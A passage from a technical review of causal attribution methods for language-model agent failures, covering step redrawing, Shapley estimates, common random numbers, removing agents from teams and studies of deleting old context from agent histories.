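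Single redraws also overcount when two steps cause a failure together, so Shah adds a Shapley estimator that treats steps as the players. The value of a set of steps is the share of bad outcomes when those steps keep their original actions and the agent redraws all the others. In one simulation, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and each did so 30% of the time when redrawn. The total effect to divide between the steps is therefore 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, but single redraws give 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second, a total of 1.61. The exact Shapley value is 0.455 for each step. The estimator returned 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for an irrelevant third step.

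This Shapley calculation leaves no gaps, unlike one that deletes documents, because every step appears in either its original or a redrawn form. But original and redrawn steps can contradict each other. If we keep the refund call and redraw the decision before it, the resulting history may show the agent deciding to refuse the refund and then issuing it.

### New randomness or the original randomness

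In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale adopts Shah's five interventions, rejects removal, and also relies on redrawing. The paper's main question is whether the later steps should use new random numbers, as in Shah's method, or reuse those from the original run, a technique called common random numbers.

A four-step example shows why this matters. Steps 0, 1 and 2 each come out as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 1 is a retrieval, and steps 0 and 2 have no influence on anything. Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is

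y = 0.5 a₁ + 0.5 a₃

where a₁ and a₃ are the results of steps 1 and 3. In the original run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing each step has these average effects:

| Step | Role | New randomness | Original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

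If the later steps are rerun with new randomness, redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval, so the average outcome falls to 0.5, the same as when the investigator redraws the retrieval directly. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every possible run of this chain, so no score threshold can separate the inert step from the decisive one. If the later steps keep their original randomness, redrawing step 0 doesn't change the retrieval or the tool call, and step 0's score is exactly 0. Redrawing the retrieval changes the retrieved value to 0 half the time. The tool call then copies that 0, so the average outcome again falls to 0.5.

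To measure the direct effect, Mahale keeps all later steps at their original actions. With the tool call fixed at 1, redrawing the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 of the total effect passes through the tool call.

However, a step can score zero and still affect the outcome. In about one run in ten, the original random number makes the tool call do the opposite of the retrieval. One of the two is then always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. Redrawing the retrieval with the original randomness therefore gives a score of exactly 0, even though the retrieval's direct effect is 0.25 in size. More reruns wouldn't help, because the two paths cancel exactly. This cancellation requires equal weights on the two paths, which Mahale chose as the worst case.

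A step can also score zero because the agent always makes the same choice there. If the shop's agent approves a refund every time it reads a given history, redrawing the approval never produces an alternative. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original. If it never differed, the test could not measure the step's effect.

Shah's rule and a measure that selects the step with the largest effect under the original randomness disagreed in 52 of 60 simulated runs. The rule always selected the tool call, where the outcome became fixed, while the other measure usually selected the retrieval, whose result made the difference to the outcome. Both selections are reasonable, but they answer different questions, so an auditor has to specify which one she asked.

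The direct effect also has a weakness, because when the redrawn retrieval is 0, the fixed tool call still acts as if it were 1, which the agent would do only 10% of the time. The same problem arose when the investigator replaced the shop agent's tracking record but kept its note about a 12-day delay. We also can't always say what percentage of an effect passed through later steps. In a variant of the chain, a step had a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through a later step, so the later step would account for 133% of the total effect of +0.30.

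### Position when the agent redraws a step

Redrawing avoids the most obvious positional problem of removal because it leaves no gap to close. A new note still comes after the same tool result, and the roles still alternate correctly. But the new note may be 45 tokens long instead of 30, which moves everything before it 15 tokens further from the refund decision. If the agent redraws a tool call, it may receive a log file of several thousand tokens instead of a 150-token tracking record.

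The inert steps in Mahale's chain score exactly zero because the later steps never read them. But a language model agent reads its whole history before each action, so a redrawn step with no relevant information can still change the next action by shifting the position of other text. Reusing the original randomness would not remove this effect. The investigator could check for it by recording each redrawn step's length and comparing outcomes for short and long versions. Keeping only redraws of the original length would hold the positions fixed, but it might also select for certain content, since a note that explains a refusal may need more words.

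Reusing randomness is also harder with a language model than in the chain. The software chooses a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and finding the token whose share of the probability covers it. If one token's probability changes, the boundaries of later tokens can move, so the same number may select a different token. For two sets of probabilities at a total variation distance of 0.18, the best possible method selects the same token 82% of the time. In Mahale's calculations, reusing the number selected the same token 63% of the time in the best case, with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and 0.4% of the time in the worst, with 100,000. The best method requires an extra pass through the model at each step, and Mahale tested neither method on a language model.

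Several other methods replace a step instead of removing it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) resets the environment to just before a chosen step, substitutes one action and lets the agent regenerate everything that follows. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies but replays the user's later messages as recorded. This keeps more of the context fixed, though the user may seem to answer something that is not in the edited conversation.

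*Who Broke the System?* (2026) looks for the earliest step where an ideal action would have turned failure into success, while Shah looks for the latest step where choosing again still makes a difference. If the shop's agent could have passed the chat to a human at the start, the first method might select that missed opportunity, and the second might select the decision to refund.

### Removing an agent from a team

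When several agents work together, the investigator can intervene on a whole agent. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compare four ways of doing so, which answer different questions:

| Intervention | Question |
|---|---|
| Remove the agent | Does the team need it? |
| Ask a language model to predict the result of removing it | How well would the team seem to do without it? |
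| Give it a different model | How much depends on the model in that role? |
| Optimise its prompt | Would better instructions help? |

One study tested teams of four or five workers on four benchmarks, with and without an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and combines the results. Measured by Shapley value, removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, while replacing its model changed the rate by −4 to +3 points. In teams without an orchestrator, removing the only agent that could write code lowered the success rate on programming problems by 62 or 64 points, but optimising that agent's prompt raised it by only 2 or 3. An agent can therefore rank first under removal and still be a poor choice for improvement. Optimising one agent's prompt gave an average success rate of 44.2% when the agent was chosen by removal scores and 49.1% when it was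 chosen by the Shapley values for prompt optimisation.

Predicting the result of a removal was often a poor substitute for rerunning the reduced team. On a crafting game, the predictions for individual tasks were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. When the researchers ranked all possible smaller teams by predicted and by actual success, the rank correlation was 0.67 to 0.80 for teams whose workers communicated only with an orchestrator, but −0.08 to 0.14 for teams whose workers also wrote to each other. Two sets of real reruns correlated at 0.76 to 0.86, so random variation explains little of the near-zero correlations.

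Removing an agent also removes its messages from what its teammates read. On a set of office tasks, removing the agent with the most favourable removal score raised success by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%. Success may have risen because the agent had been making mistakes, or because the others worked better with less text to read. The team is cheaper to run in either case, but judging the agent's contributions requires knowing which explanation is correct.

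Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that this change in reading matter is a systematic problem. They consider replacing an agent's message with an empty one. If a later agent reads the message word for word, the distribution of what it reads shifts by at least the probability that the first agent would have written something. Agents nearly always write something, so the total variation distance is close to its maximum of 1. The resulting bias B in the score satisfies

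|B| ≤ (V_max − V_min) × distance

where V_max and V_min are the team's highest and lowest expected results, depending on what the later agent reads. If the team's chance of success ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, the bias can be at most 0.3. It can also be zero, if the later agents do equally well with either text. More reruns make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the bias.

Chen and colleagues call this a bias because they want to compare a message with others that the same agent could have written, not with the absence of a message. The bias shifts the scores of all alternative messages at one step by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it differs between steps, so it can distort the comparisons between steps that attribution requires. The proof covers the lost information and the changed arrangement together and doesn't show how much each contributes.

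Their own method samples alternative messages for the same slot, continues the run from each and compares the results. The comparison is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects the later steps, or if the rerun redraws any unrecorded random part. Resetting the text wouldn't, for example, reverse a refund that the shop had already paid. With four continuations per message, the method's rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16, close to the 0.73 between two such references.

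These figures come from a team of two agents. With four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative, the correlation between rankings from two halves of the data was 0.64 for the first message in that team but 0.01 for the first message in a chain of ten agents. The correlation was lower in the longer chain mainly because the alternatives at its start led to almost equal results. Redrawing the first step of a long run may therefore reveal very little about that step.

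### Agents that fetch deleted text again

Developers often delete old text from an agent's history to save money, and studies of this practice show how agents respond. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, ran two programming agents on 100 real software issues under 42 deletion schemes, for a total of 9,400 runs. In the schemes below, the software deleted a random share of tool outputs once they were two turns old and left a one-line note in place of each. The table shows the tasks solved out of 100 and the change in the median number of turns:

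| Tool outputs deleted | Mini-SWE-agent: solved | Turns | Trae agent: solved | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | | 74.6 | |
| 25% | 72 | +3% | 74 | +3% |
| 50% | 73 | +21% | 72 | +19% |
| 75% | 70 | +14% | 70 | +36% |
| 100% | 69 | +19% | 70 | +73% |

Deleting old outputs barely changed the number of tasks solved, but this may understate their value because the agents often fetched the missing text again. When the software deleted half of the old outputs, Trae agent later fetched 27% of the deleted file contents again, compared with 9% of those it still had. Since the software chose the outputs at random, the deletion probably caused the difference. When the software deleted every output before the agent had read it, Mini-SWE-agent solved 14 tasks and Trae agent solved none.

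Fetching a file again also changes its position in the context. In unaltered runs, the typical gap between reading a file and fetching it again was 12 turns for Trae agent and six for Mini-SWE-agent. After a deletion, text that would have been many turns back may reappear at the end of the context, just before the next decision. The comparison is then between the text in its original place and the same text in a new place, with extra calls and a note in between. If the model uses recent text more readily, deletion could even improve a decision that depended on the deleted file.

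The text left after a removal can also affect the agent's performance. One study tested schemes that deleted half of the tool output before the agent read it. Trae agent solved 73 tasks when the software removed whole outputs, but only 29 when it removed random tokens from every output. The agent sometimes mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. The two schemes removed about the same amount of text but not the same information, since the first left half of the outputs intact. The study ran each scheme only once per task, so a difference of a few tasks would be weak evidence, but the difference here was 44 tasks.

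Wang and colleagues found even less connection between the amount deleted and its consequences. They deleted random tokens from an agent's past reasoning and left its actions and tool outputs alone. On 80 tasks, the total input that the model processed fell as follows:

| Reasoning deleted | Fall in total input |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53.7% |
| 10% | 60.5% |
| 20% | 44.0% |
| 40% | 51.2% |
| 100% | 63.6% |

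Deleting 10% of the reasoning can't directly save 60% of the input, so most of the saving must come from differences in the later runs. Wang and colleagues call this trajectory amplification. Every scheme also raised the average reward, from 0.627 to at least 0.676, so it's possible that the unaltered runs were unusually long and unsuccessful. The figures are good evidence that total token use doesn't track the amount deleted, but weaker evidence that deletion caused savings of this size.

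A smaller test started from one fixed point in an office task. The agent made an average of 5.00 further calls with all its reasoning, 4.00 with 5% of it deleted, 7.33 with 10% deleted, and 5.33 with all of it deleted. The final score was 0.876 after both the 5% and 10% deletions and 0.872 with the full history, so the deleted reasoning had almost no value by that measure. However, the agent made fewer calls after the 5% deletion and more after the 10% deletion. These averages may rest on only a few runs, so the exact pattern could be chance.

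In the clearest case, the hidden step was an error message. When the agent could see the message, it went straight to editing the code in all nine trials. When the message was hidden, the agent first ran another command in all nine trials and got the same error again. If it then made the same edit, an attribution score based on the finished code would be zero, even though the agent had needed the message and retrieved it again.

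Rerunning the agent after deleting a step measures how well it performs without that text, including its ability to recover. This suits a developer who plans to delete old text, but it doesn't isolate the value of the deleted information. The first decision after the deletion comes closest to doing so, because the agent hasn't yet had a chance to replace what it lost. An investigator can compare the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions under three conditions: with the original text, with a placeholder of equal length, and with the text removed and the gap closed. She can use these comparisons to estimate the effects of content and arrangement before the runs diverge, then report recovery separately as the number of extra calls and the share of deleted text that the agent fetched again.
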